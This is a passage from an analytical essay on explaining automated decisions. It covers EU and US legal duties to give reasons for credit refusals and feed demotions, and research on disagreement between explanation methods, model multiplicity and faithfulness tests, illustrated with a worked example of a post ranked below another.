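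The word "actually" rules out the loose reading of Hadfield. An agency that cited a legitimate reason it had not used would break the law. But the Court did not require the agency to show that its principles were good. *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that CK faced two automated decisions, the calculation of her score and the operator's refusal, which arguably rested on a minimum score. Only the first was before the Court, so she could learn what had lowered her score without learning why the operator had chosen that minimum. For post A, the equivalent would be explaining the 0.5 without mentioning B.

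A company that only supplies scores can also have duties. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A firm that ranks applicants for other companies may be in the same position.

Górski thinks that these rights easily turn into a "regulatory fiction", in which a lender complies on paper and the applicant learns nothing useful. For example, a bank might tell a man that his age of 55 contributed 40 percent to the rejection. Some courts had required even less before the 2025 ruling. An Amsterdam appeal court and Austria's Federal Administrative Court accepted the general weights for all cases, even though another factor might have decided the particular case. Górski thinks "explanation" in these laws should include a justification, with the facts, the relevant legal and contractual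 rules, and an argument from these to the decision. In support, he cites official EU guidelines, under which companies should explain why they consider the data they use pertinent.

His reading is attractive, but he is too critical of technical methods. He says their output gives applicants nothing they can act on, yet he also describes methods that tell a person which step would reverse a refusal, such as cancelling some credit cards. The applicant can act on that, but needs a justification to argue that the bank should not have counted the cards. Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law, and likewise found that different laws call for different properties. They concluded that current methods do not fully meet these requirements, especially on correctness.

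The newest of these duties to take effect comes from the Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. The directive covers any credit check that involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision, and it lets applicants give their own view and ask for a review.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part, so it could help a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after seeing a model's ranking. *Déjà vu?* concludes that Article 86 complements data protection law for reasons like this. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the right, so Górski thinks credit applicants must rely on the directive instead. Social media feeds are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 86 does not cover them.

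The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The proposal left Article 86 unchanged, but it would delay the rule that defines which systems are high-risk. During such a delay, it could be unclear whether a rejected applicant's right to an explanation applied to any system.

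Public authorities have the strictest duty. *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that they must state all the factual and legal grounds for an administrative decision, whereas for private decisions the law may ask only for the main features or the combination of features that led to the result. It adds that learning algorithms are not designed to handle legal grounds. When a public body uses a model to rank applicants for housing, an official therefore has to supply the legal grounds.

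### The American duty to name the cause

American credit law is closer to a pure duty to report causes. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but it lets the lender choose the method for selecting the reasons.

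Under the commentary, if the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason for the decision, the lender must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what the car has to do with creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. A notice that said "type of web browser" could therefore satisfy the duty to give reasons. The applicant would have to use other law, mainly the ban on discrimination, to challenge the use of that factor.

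In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces these rules, issued guidance that lenders could not excuse themselves by claiming their models were too complex to explain. It withdrew the guidance on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the statutory duty remained. The withdrawal therefore did not exempt lenders with opaque models.

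In November 2025 the Bureau also proposed narrowing the ban on discrimination so that Regulation B would no longer recognise *disparate impact*, a claim that a seemingly neutral factor harms a protected group without sufficient reason. An applicant rejected because of a browser whose users mostly belonged to one ethnic group would naturally make this claim. Without it, the applicant could still learn the cause but would be less able to make the lender justify using it.

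The United States has no general right to an explanation outside credit. Colorado will require explanations of consequential automated decisions from 1 January 2027, under a law it re-enacted in May 2026.

### Demotions and ordinary low positions

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must give the author a clear and specific statement of reasons. The Act expressly counts demotion in a feed as a restriction. It therefore separates demotion on these grounds from other ranking decisions, a distinction that none of the technical views makes. The statement must give the facts the platform relied on, the rule, why the post falls under it, and how to appeal. The requirement does not cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk.

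If a post ranks low merely because the platform expects people to prefer other posts, its author gets no individual reasons. Article 27 requires only that the platform's terms set out the main parameters of its recommender, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. X gives such a reason when it comments that reports carry a large weight because they are so rare, which justifies part of the system but doesn't explain why any particular post ranks where it does.

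It is practical to require a statement of reasons when a post is demoted for breaking a rule, but not every time a post ranks low. If every low position required one, a single refresh of one user's feed on X would produce thousands. Unlike an ordinary low position, a demotion for breaking a rule is also an accusation against the author, who may be innocent.

Whether the platform owes an author an individual statement about a deduction depends on whether the deduction enforces a rule, not on whether it changed the ranking. Suppose the platform's terms forbid near-duplicate posts and the 2.5-point deduction enforces that rule, while the model learned the other deductions from what viewers like. The platform owes A's author a statement about the duplicate text, although A would still rank below B without that deduction. It owes no individual statement about the link and the new account, although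 the 4 points deducted for them put A below B. If the 4-point deduction instead enforced a rule against spam and the model had learned the 2.5-point one, the platform would owe a statement about the link and the new account but not about the duplicate text, even though every score would be the same.

Courts have begun to enforce the duty. X restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student, making it hard to find through search, and did not properly tell him why. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached Article 17. In a companion case it held that the restriction was also an automated decision with significant effects on him, partly because he used the account professionally, so data protection law entitled him to an explanation too. A person can therefore have both rights at once, but both depended here on a restriction X had imposed, so the rulings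 do not entitle authors to reasons for every post that does badly.

Some cases are hard to classify as either a sanction or a prediction. For example, X does not count predicted replies for posts that it labels as fishing for replies. If this enforces a rule against such posts, X should give each author a statement of reasons, and a monthly summary of labels would probably not be specific enough. But X could argue that it is only correcting an inflated prediction, as part of ordinary ranking. A platform could also train its model on past violations until the model itself ranked similar posts lower. These posts would drop as many places as before, but their authors would find it much harder to show that anyone had demoted them.

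## Whether a decision has one rationale

Post A now has several main reasons for ranking below B. Under Shapley's formula, the main reason is the report or the link, depending on the baseline, while the smallest changes that would reverse the ranking involve the link or the account's age. Explanations of one decision can vary because two methods differ, because one method gives a new result when rerun, because several sets of facts fit the same definition of a reason, or because an equally good model would have reached the same decision in another way.

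Some of this disagreement can arise without error. {L, N, R} and {L, N, D} are each a sufficient reason for A's place, and more computation won't eliminate either, because both are facts about the model. The same can happen with circuits, when several parts of a network could each produce its output. The other kinds of disagreement are harder to judge.

### Methods that disagree about one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the conflict between methods in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They instead checked whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order, and whether each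 feature counted for or against the result.

The team then compared six attribution methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients and three others that use gradients. They measured agreement partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative correlation for some defendants. Random error explains little of this conflict, because the team ran the sampling methods until further samples made little difference, and the data have only seven features, so they could compute the Shapley values exactly.

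Agreement was worse for news articles, where two methods usually put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions. For photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of the picture, had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.001 for Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In about a third of the answers, participants cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and in another third they said that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition favors explanations that seem plausible, whether or not they are faithful to the model. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb,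 five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Two correct methods can disagree sharply. Removing A's features one at a time raises its score by 4 points for the link, 4 for the new account, 3 for the report and 2.5 for the near-duplicate text. The Shapley shares, measured from an old account, are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The rank correlation between the lists is −0.78, though every number is exact. The first list gives the effect of removing a single feature, and the second divides the total loss among the features. They differ only because the link and the new account act together. For a plain sum such as $10-4L-3R-2.5D$, they would be identical.

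Sarpong and Commey therefore consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct, because the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. However, a conflict reveals an error if both methods are supposed to compute the same quantity, as Kernel SHAP and an exact Shapley calculation are. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train the model. That would spare engineers some confusion, but the platform would be changing its model to suit the explanations, and methods that agree can still all be wrong.

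### One method, run twice

Even a single method can give conflicting explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the example of Alice, whom a model refuses a loan. Two runs of SHAP on the same model and the same refusal produced explanations with no factors in common. One run attributed the refusal to the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan, and the other to her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

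Each run draws a new random sample of reference data, which can change the shares. Suppose half of the platform's reference posts come from new accounts and none has A's other faults. The link and the report should then each have a share of exactly 3 points. A random sample of 100 posts has a 46 percent chance of containing more than 50 from new accounts, which puts the link ahead, and the same chance of containing fewer than 50, which puts the report ahead.

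Across four datasets and several kinds of model, Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning an explanation often changed the top features, even when the model was confident of its prediction. The usual measure of distance between two attributions could miss this, since a small change in the numbers can reorder the features. Replacing the random sample with a few typical cases made the runs more consistent, but the results could be far from those computed on the full data, so a consistent explanation may still be inaccurate.

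This kind of multiplicity is the easiest to reduce. Once someone fixes the value function, including the reference data, Shapley's formula has one answer, and the differences between runs are errors in estimating it. In one of the tests, explaining 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. A lender could use a hundred times as much computing time on one disputed refusal to reduce these errors.

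### Models that decide alike

Suppose that in the platform's training data every link came from a new account and every new account posted a link. L and N then have the same value in every training post, and so does their product. The data cannot distinguish the platform's model from one that takes off 4 points for any link, or from one that takes off 4 points for any new account:

$$10-4L-3R-2.5D \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10-4N-3R-2.5D.$$

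All three models fit the data equally well and give post A a score of 0.5. The table uses an unremarkable post from an old account as the baseline.

| What costs 4 points | Smallest changes that put A above B | Largest Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| A link from a new account (the platform's model) | {L}, {N}, {R, D} | Report, 3 |
| Any link | {L}, {R, D} | Link, 4 |
| Any new account | {N}, {R, D} | New account, 4 |

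If the platform had happened to train the model that penalises any link, the account's age would not be a reason, and waiting for the account to age would not help. The models disagree only about posts unlike any in the training data, such as an old account's post with a link. Scoring that post and a new account's post with no link would show which of the three models the platform uses.

Real features rarely coincide so perfectly, but equally successful models often do rely on different features. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four kinds of tree-based model and a logistic regression, a linear model, on each of 24 datasets. He kept only cases where all five made the same yes-or-no decision, about 68 percent on average, and compared SHAP attributions between pairs of models for each case. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the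 93,510 comparisons, and the two models had different sets of top three features in 76.8 percent.

These differences could matter to the people concerned. For defendants whom both models rated high-risk, the main reason for the rating was prior convictions in XGBoost, a tree-based model, and age in the logistic regression. On census data used to predict income, sex was typically among the top three features for the logistic regression but not for XGBoost. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could therefore flag one model and pass the other, even though both had made the same decisions.

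Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement to the type of model. Attributions from two tree-based models had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based and a linear model. A linear model cannot represent interactions between features, so more data will not necessarily close this gap. Some of the gap may also come from how he calculated the attributions, since he computed them exactly for the trees but estimated them by sampling for the logistic regression.

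His strongest evidence is also weaker than it looks. When he retrained XGBoost on the same data with a different random seed, the attributions agreed perfectly, and he concluded that retraining contributes no disagreement. But *The Attribution Impossibility* points out that XGBoost uses its seed only if it samples rows or features at random. He used default settings, so he may have trained the same model twice. Among neural networks of the same design, which start from random values, attributions had a correlation below 0.5 in 34 percent of comparisons.

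### Why interchangeable features have no stable order

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove that retraining can make a ranking of features unreliable however carefully somebody computes it. Write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, for example the average size of its SHAP value over a dataset. They define three properties of a ranking:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
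- It is *stable* if it stays the same whichever of the possible trained models one explains.
- It is *complete* if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with shares that add up or with the complete reason.)

The proof assumes only that training can produce two models, $f$ and $f'$, that order some pair of features differently. Suppose $j$ matters more in $f$ and $k$ matters more in $f'$. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. If it puts $j$ above $k$, stability requires the same order for $f'$, but faithfulness to $f'$ requires the reverse. If it puts $k$ above $j$, the same conflict arises for $f$.

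Such pairs of models exist whenever two features play interchangeable roles in the data. If one feature matters more in a model, swapping the two produces another model that is just as accurate. The model that penalises any link and the model that penalises any new account are one such pair. If training is equally likely to favour either feature, any fixed order of importance is wrong for half of the models.

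The paper's result that no ranking has all three properties applies when features are both strongly correlated and about equally important. Its subtitle mentions only the first condition, "under collinearity". In data on breast tumours, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2 percent. A dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans had three correlated pairs, none of them unstable.

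To find out how common the problem is, the three researchers trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one correlated pair, more than 10 percent of the models reversed the order that the others gave. Fifty-two datasets, or 68 percent, were unstable. The rate was 35 percent for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93 percent for the rest.

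One bad pair is enough to make a dataset unstable, so these figures do not mean that most rankings are worthless. The researchers call 68 percent a lower bound because 20 models are too few to detect many pairs near the threshold. But by their calculation, a pair with a true reversal rate of 5 percent has a 7.5 percent chance of crossing the threshold, and a dataset can contain hundreds of pairs. The survey's figure could therefore be too low or too high, but it does show that the problem is common in the kind of data researchers use as benchmarks.

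### Averaging and reporting ties

Since no ranking can have all three properties, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance over them, and reports a tie if the difference between two features is too small to be reliable. In an artificial test with groups of correlated features, averaging 25 models brought the rate of reversals within a group below 1 percent. In another such test, the rate fell from 16–19 percent to 3–4 percent.

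Twenty-five models are not always enough. The two measures of tumour size still changed places 29.8 percent of the time. The paper reports no reversals with 50 models, but the team had trained only 50 for this dataset, so presumably there was just one such average and nothing to compare it with. Their formula for keeping reversals below 5 percent requires about

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

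models, where $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between the two features and $\sigma$ is how much that difference varies from model to model. For the tumour measures this comes to about 120.

The averaged ranking describes what a training procedure tends to produce, and the deployed model may differ from it. Averaging the model that penalises any link with the one that penalises any new account gives L and N 2 points each, which is a fair summary of the pair but doesn't describe either model. *The Attribution Impossibility* recommends that a lender whose model has two interchangeable features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, name both as joint reasons for a refusal, so that the notice stays the same after retraining. But if the deployed model relied almost entirely on income, the notice would name a factor that barely affected the decision, and American credit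 law requires the notice to state the factors the lender actually used.

### From a whole dataset to one decision

The theorem and the survey are about importance across a dataset, whereas A's author asks about one post. The proof still applies to a single post because it doesn't depend on $\varphi$ being an average. If two equally good models order the features of one post differently, no ranking of that post's features can be faithful to both models and also stable and complete.

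It is less clear how often this happens for single decisions. *The Attribution Impossibility* argues that explanations of single decisions are, on average, at least as unstable as dataset-wide ones, because averaging over many cases smooths out the variation between models. The argument requires the randomness of training to be roughly independent of the case. It also assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged, which need not be true. Suppose the link matters much more than the account's age for half of all posts, and much less for the other half. Each post then has a clear order of features that stays the same after retraining, but the two features' averages are almost equal, so their order could change with every retraining.

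The paper's direct evidence on single decisions comes from a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus. Of the 6,602 applicants whom the lender refused, 43.2 percent got a different main reason depending on which of 25 models was used to explain the refusal. An applicant could fall in this group if just one model gave a different reason, so the chance that the next retraining changes a given person's reason may be much lower. With averaging, everyone's main reason was stable, though for 12.3 percent it was a tie between kinds of income.

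### Only one model made the decision

Someone defending the platform could say that these rival models are irrelevant to the explanation, because the platform ran only one model, and that model took 4 points off post A for a link from a new account. *The Attribution Impossibility* accepts that a fixed model gives a fixed ranking, and that the instability appears only when people retrain, audit or compare models.

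This reply seems right as an answer to "What caused this result?" If two judges would have convicted a defendant for different reasons, the reasons of the judge who heard the case still explain the verdict. But the reply does not resolve the choice of baseline or the problem of several sufficient reasons, both of which arise within a single model.

It is also less convincing when the author wants to plan. Under the platform's model, the post would rank above B if it came from an older account. But if the platform retrains before the account is old enough, and the new model penalises any link, the advice to wait will be useless. A careful platform would say which model its advice applies to and how long it expects to use that model.

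Rival models also matter for justification. Suppose the platform cites its data to justify counting the account's age. The model that penalises any link fits the same data equally well without using age, so the data alone cannot justify counting it. The platform must also give a reason for choosing one model over the other, and that choice could determine the rank of the first old account to post a link.

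### One answer by rule

Another reply is that much of the disagreement comes from vague questions. A regulator could require every platform to use Shapley's formula to divide the difference in score between a post and a stated baseline, with the same reference data and enough computation to make the error negligible. Two competent people explaining the same model would then get the same shares. The rule would also stop a company from trying different methods until it found a reason it liked.

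Thackshanaramana suggests a rule for when to give an explanation. It averages the rank correlations between the attributions of several models that agree on the decision. If the average is above 0.7, the institution may report an explanation, and if it is below 0.5, it should not present any single explanation as definitive. In his tests, explanations above 0.7 agreed with those of a further model 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for those below 0.5. He describes the score as a heuristic without formal guarantees. Because it measures agreement between models, an explanation that is exactly true of the deployed model could still score low.

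A rule of this kind gives a single set of shares, but only because somebody chose the rule. If the baseline were a new account instead of an old one, A's main reason would be the link instead of the report. Even a unique set of shares may not give a unique main reason. When the shares divide A's place below B, with an old account as the baseline, the link and the new account tie.

### A set as the answer

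An explanation can also give all the reasons when there are several. The complete reason does this for one model by joining all the sufficient reasons for a decision into a single statement. *Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for many models, explaining a prediction using only the statements on which every sufficiently accurate model agrees. If these models disagree about which of two features matters more, the explanation leaves the two unordered.

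In an example from Laberge and colleagues, five neural networks predict a quantity from four features, the first two of which play the same role in the true formula. The second feature was more important than the first in four of the networks and less important in the other. Averaging the attributions put the second feature ahead, 4.65 to 3.90, although the network with the opposite order was the second most accurate of the five. They leave these two features unordered but place both above the third, and the third above the fourth, because these rankings hold in all five networks.

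Applied to the three models for post A, this method leaves only one comparison of Shapley shares, which is that the report matters more than the near-duplicate text. The models agree on more if the author asks what would change the ranking. All three would rank A above B if A had no link and came from an old account, or if A had neither the report nor the near-duplicate text. They agree because the training data could contain both kinds of post, and models that fit the data must score such posts alike. They disagree when only the link or only the account's age changes, because no training post had a link without a new account, or a new account without a link.

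The author gets advice that will probably still hold after retraining, but has to change two things where one would have been enough for the deployed model. The answer also depends on which models count as good enough. A looser standard of accuracy lets in more models, which can only reduce what holds for all of them. Laberge and colleagues can search the whole set of good models for additive models, random forests and one other type, but not for a transformer like X's. A platform of that size could compare at most a handful of retrained models, and a reason that holds for all of those might not hold for the next one.

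## Whether faithfulness can be tested

An explanation should be true of the model that made the decision, whichever of several possible reasons it names. Nobody has a list of a large neural network's real reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They change the input, run the model again and see whether the result changes as the explanation implies.

For post A these tests are easy to run and exact, because anyone can read the scoring rule. But they still give different answers about which explanation is the most faithful.

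### Three tests applied to post A

Let $g(x)$ be the number of points the model deducts from a post with features $x$. Post A loses 9.5 points, and it ranks below B as long as it loses more than 6. Deleting a feature means setting it to 0, so the baseline is again an unremarkable post from an old account.

Suppose an explanation names a set of features $S$ as the reason for A's low score. Write $x_{\setminus S}$ for the post without those features and $x_S$ for a post with only those features. Two common tests, which Shanklin and colleagues take from work on text classifiers, are

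$$\text{comprehensiveness}=g(x)-g(x_{\setminus S}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=g(x)-g(x_S).$$

*Comprehensiveness* is high if deleting the named features removes much of the deduction. *Sufficiency* is low if the named features alone produce most of the deduction, so a lower score is better. Sufficiency is a weaker test than the search for a sufficient reason, because it tries only one setting of the other features.

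| Features named | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Link and report | 7 | 6.5 |
| Link and near-duplicate | 6.5 | 7 |
| Report and near-duplicate | 5.5 | 4 |
| Link and new account | 4 | 5.5 |

Replacing the link with the new account in the first two rows leaves the numbers unchanged. The best pair is the link and the report by comprehensiveness, but the report and the near-duplicate text by sufficiency. Deleting the link cancels the 4-point deduction for a link from a new account, so an explanation that names only the link gets full credit for the deduction. Keeping the link without the new account restores none of that deduction.

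Both tests measure points, but the author asked about the order of two posts. Deleting either the link or the new account alone moves A past B, while deleting either the report or the near-duplicate text alone does not. Comprehensiveness ranks the pairs the opposite way, since it is higher for the report and the near-duplicate text (5.5) than for the link and the new account (4). Deleting a whole pair and checking the order doesn't separate the two pairs, because A passes B whichever pair we delete.

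The third test is for attributions, which give a number for each feature. *Infidelity* measures how badly those numbers predict changes in the score:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi\cdot I-[g(x)-g(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions, and $I$ is a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution $\mu$ that the tester chooses. For post A, $I$ has a 1 for each deleted feature and a 0 for the others, so $\phi\cdot I$ is the sum of the deleted features' attributions. The term in square brackets is the number of points that A actually regains.

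The previous section compared two exact attributions for A: the effects of removing each feature alone (4 for the link, 4 for the new account, and 3 and 2.5 for the other two features) and the Shapley shares (2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in the same order). The table shows the infidelity of each (lower is better) when $\mu$ deletes a fixed number of randomly chosen features.

| Features deleted at once | Single-removal effects | Shapley shares |
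|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 |

Each attribution is perfect under one choice of $\mu$ and poor under another, so the infidelity formula doesn't determine which is more faithful until somebody chooses the deletions.

Tests also give conflicting results on real models. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, found that four deletion-based tests gave different rankings of methods for explaining image classifiers. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one test often ranked lowest on another. They advise researchers to use several tests and report any conflicting results.

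### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues explain why such disagreements are to be expected. They write tests of this kind in a common form,

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\,[\ell(\omega)],$$

where $e$ is the explanation. The rule $\nu$ generates the comparisons $\omega$, each of which sets the original input against an altered one. The function $\ell$ assesses how the model responds to a comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the assessments into one number. Someone who asks only for a "faithful" explanation has chosen none of the three.

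They rewrote eight published tests in this form and showed that each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

| Test | What the tester changes | What counts in the explanation's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Features, by a chosen distribution | Attributions predict the change in score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features of one size | Sets with larger attributions cause larger falls |
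| Comprehensiveness | The named features | The score falls |
| AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) | The top-ranked features, step by step | The score falls early |
| PGI (prediction gap on important features) | The top-ranked features, by random noise | The score moves, up or down |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the named features | The score stays high |
| Insertion | A blurred input, to which the tester restores the top-ranked features | The score recovers early |
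| PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | Everything except the top-ranked features, by random noise | The score hardly moves |

Faithfulness correlation combines its comparisons by computing a correlation, and the other seven take an average.

Shanklin and colleagues give three possible reasons why tests of faithfulness disagree. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is. They may share one idea but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they may be measuring the same quantity with different errors, in which case better measurement would bring the results together. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second explanation. Post A is evidence against the third, since its numbers conflict even though they contain no measurement error.

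Shanklin and colleagues argue against the first source on the grounds that all eight tests check an explanation's claim against the model's outputs. This is true, but supporters of the mechanistic view would want more than a check against outputs. The two small networks that might compute A's score, one with a detector for the combination and one that gives points back to old accounts, produce the same output for every input. Any explanation therefore gets the same result for both networks on each of the eight tests, although the networks take 4 points off A's score in different ways. Shanklin and colleagues mention the view that a faithful explanation must match the internal computation, and they leave tests that alter the model itself outside their framework. Their conclusion is convincing for explanations of behaviour, which are usually what someone asking how to change a result needs.

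### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from the bank Wells Fargo to show how a purpose can settle these choices. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to select the principal reasons that American lenders must give rejected applicants, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

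The lender's model predicts an applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses credit if it exceeds a cutoff. The procedure picks a reference profile that would qualify for credit and takes the difference between the predictions for the applicant and the reference profile, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment). It then uses Shapley's formula, with the reference profile as the baseline, to divide this difference among the applicant's characteristics. The characteristics with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

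Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. One applicant had a predicted default probability of 0.294, above the cutoff of 0.25. Credit age, the time since the applicant's first credit product, accounted for 59 percent of the difference from the reference, and recent credit inquiries accounted for most of the rest.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that selecting the largest shares is equivalent to maximising a form of faithfulness correlation. The test replaces random groups of characteristics with the reference values, giving most weight to very small and very large groups. A notice scores well if the prediction improves most when the replaced group contains many of the characteristics the notice names. The procedure's notices always get the top score, so the score is evidence for them only if the test is the right one for credit refusals.

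They find good grounds for one part of it, a reference close to the cutoff. A notice explains why the lender refused credit instead of granting it, and it should help applicants see where they fell short of qualifying. The official commentary on the American rules also mentions comparing applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's example uses a much stronger profile, with a default probability of 0.016. The example divides the gap between the applicant and this profile, but only about 7 percent of that gap, on the log-odds scale, lies between the applicant and the cutoff. The rest separates an applicant who would barely qualify from an excellent one.

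Restricting the reference to applicants near the cutoff still leaves a choice of which applicants to include. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) compared two reference sets in a simulation. Sudjianto also co-wrote the Wells Fargo procedure. Both sets contained only applicants who had just passed. One was a broad sample, and the other contained those whom the model treated most like the rejected applicant. Switching between the sets changed the leading reason for 32 percent of rejected applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7 percent.

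One rejected applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 percent of the available credit. The overdue account was the leading reason for the rejection when the applicant was compared with the broad sample. Credit use became the leading reason when the comparison was with more similar applicants, who all had overdue accounts too but used only 27 percent of their credit on average. A notice could truthfully give either reason if it identified the comparison group.

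Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat characteristics that act together. If the procedure chose two reasons for post A, with an old account as the reference, it would name the report and the near-duplicate text, which have the largest shares. But removing just the link, or just making the account older, would restore more points than removing either of these. If the platform had recorded the account's age wrongly, the notice would give the author no reason to check it. This counts against the procedure if the notice is supposed to help people find errors.

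Ranking features by the effect of removing each one alone also has a flaw. Suppose the model took off the 4 points if a post had a link *or* came from a new account. Removing just one of these from post A wouldn't change its score, so neither would count as a reason, although together they lower the score by 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. A list of the smallest changes that reverse the ranking works for both models, because the link and the new account appear separately for the first and as a pair for the second. But some reasons on it would have to be combinations, which a plain list of principal reasons doesn't include.

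### Deleting films from a user's history

For recommenders, the usual test deletes items from a user's history. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2025) evaluates its own method, SPINRec, with many such tests on three recommenders. SPINRec adapts Integrated Gradients to user histories. Integrated Gradients follows a path from a baseline to the actual input. An empty history makes a poor baseline because items the user never chose stay at zero along the whole path and get no credit, although their absence also influences modern recommenders. SPINRec therefore starts from the histories of several other users, which produces several explanations, and keeps the one that scores best on a faithfulness test.

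The table shows MovieLens results for one type of neural recommender. Each explanation names two films from the user's history as the reason for the top recommendation. The last two columns give the recommendation's new score as a multiple of its original score.

| Method | Still in the top five without the two films (lower is better) | Score without the two films (lower is better) | Score with only the two films (higher is better) |
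|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 90.3% | 0.81 | 3.63 |
| FIA (estimates each film's influence) | 92.1% | 0.81 | 2.00 |
| Cosine similarity | 97.6% | 0.90 | 2.81 |
| LXR | 98.3% | 0.91 | 2.82 |
| SHAP, adapted to recommenders | 99.4% | 0.99 | 0.62 |

SPINRec did best in nearly all the tests, but the order of the other methods depends on the test. Cosine similarity selects the past films most similar to the recommended one, without checking what happens if they are missing. It does better than FIA when the recommender is given only the selected films, but worse when those films are deleted.

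The absolute results are modest. Nine in ten recommendations stayed in the top five after the two films in SPINRec's explanation were deleted, and 69 percent stayed after four were deleted. Two films are seldom the whole reason for a recommendation, so even the best available short explanation can leave most of the result unexplained.

SPINRec also has an advantage in these comparisons because it selects its explanations with the kind of test later used to rank it. A version without the sampled histories and the selection did about as well as FIA. Selecting this way is legitimate, since anyone with access to the recommender can run the test before choosing an explanation. But a high score then shows only how well SPINRec meets the chosen criterion, not whether the criterion is a good one.

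The last column of the table gives a reason for doubt. The recommendation's score was on average 3.6 times as high with only SPINRec's two films as with the full history. Perhaps the user's other films lowered the score. But the recommender may also behave differently with a history of two films, which is probably unlike most of the histories it learned from.

### Inputs unlike the training data

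Models are trained on real inputs, but deleting features can produce inputs that never occur. The data where every link came from a new account contained no posts with links from old accounts, and three equally good models disagreed about such a post. Deleting N from post A therefore shows how the deployed model treats a kind of post it has never seen. The result is true of that model, but it may depend on chance in training.

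The problem is worse for images and text, where deleting part of the input may leave a grey patch or a broken sentence. If the score then falls, the deleted part may have been important, or the model may just handle damaged inputs badly.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several remedies. One of them, ROAR, removes the supposedly important features and retrains the model, so that inputs without those features resemble its training data. But the retrained model is different from the deployed one. If the platform removed the account's age from its data and retrained, the new model could take off 4 points for any link and fit the data just as well. The account's age would then look unimportant, although the deployed model uses it.

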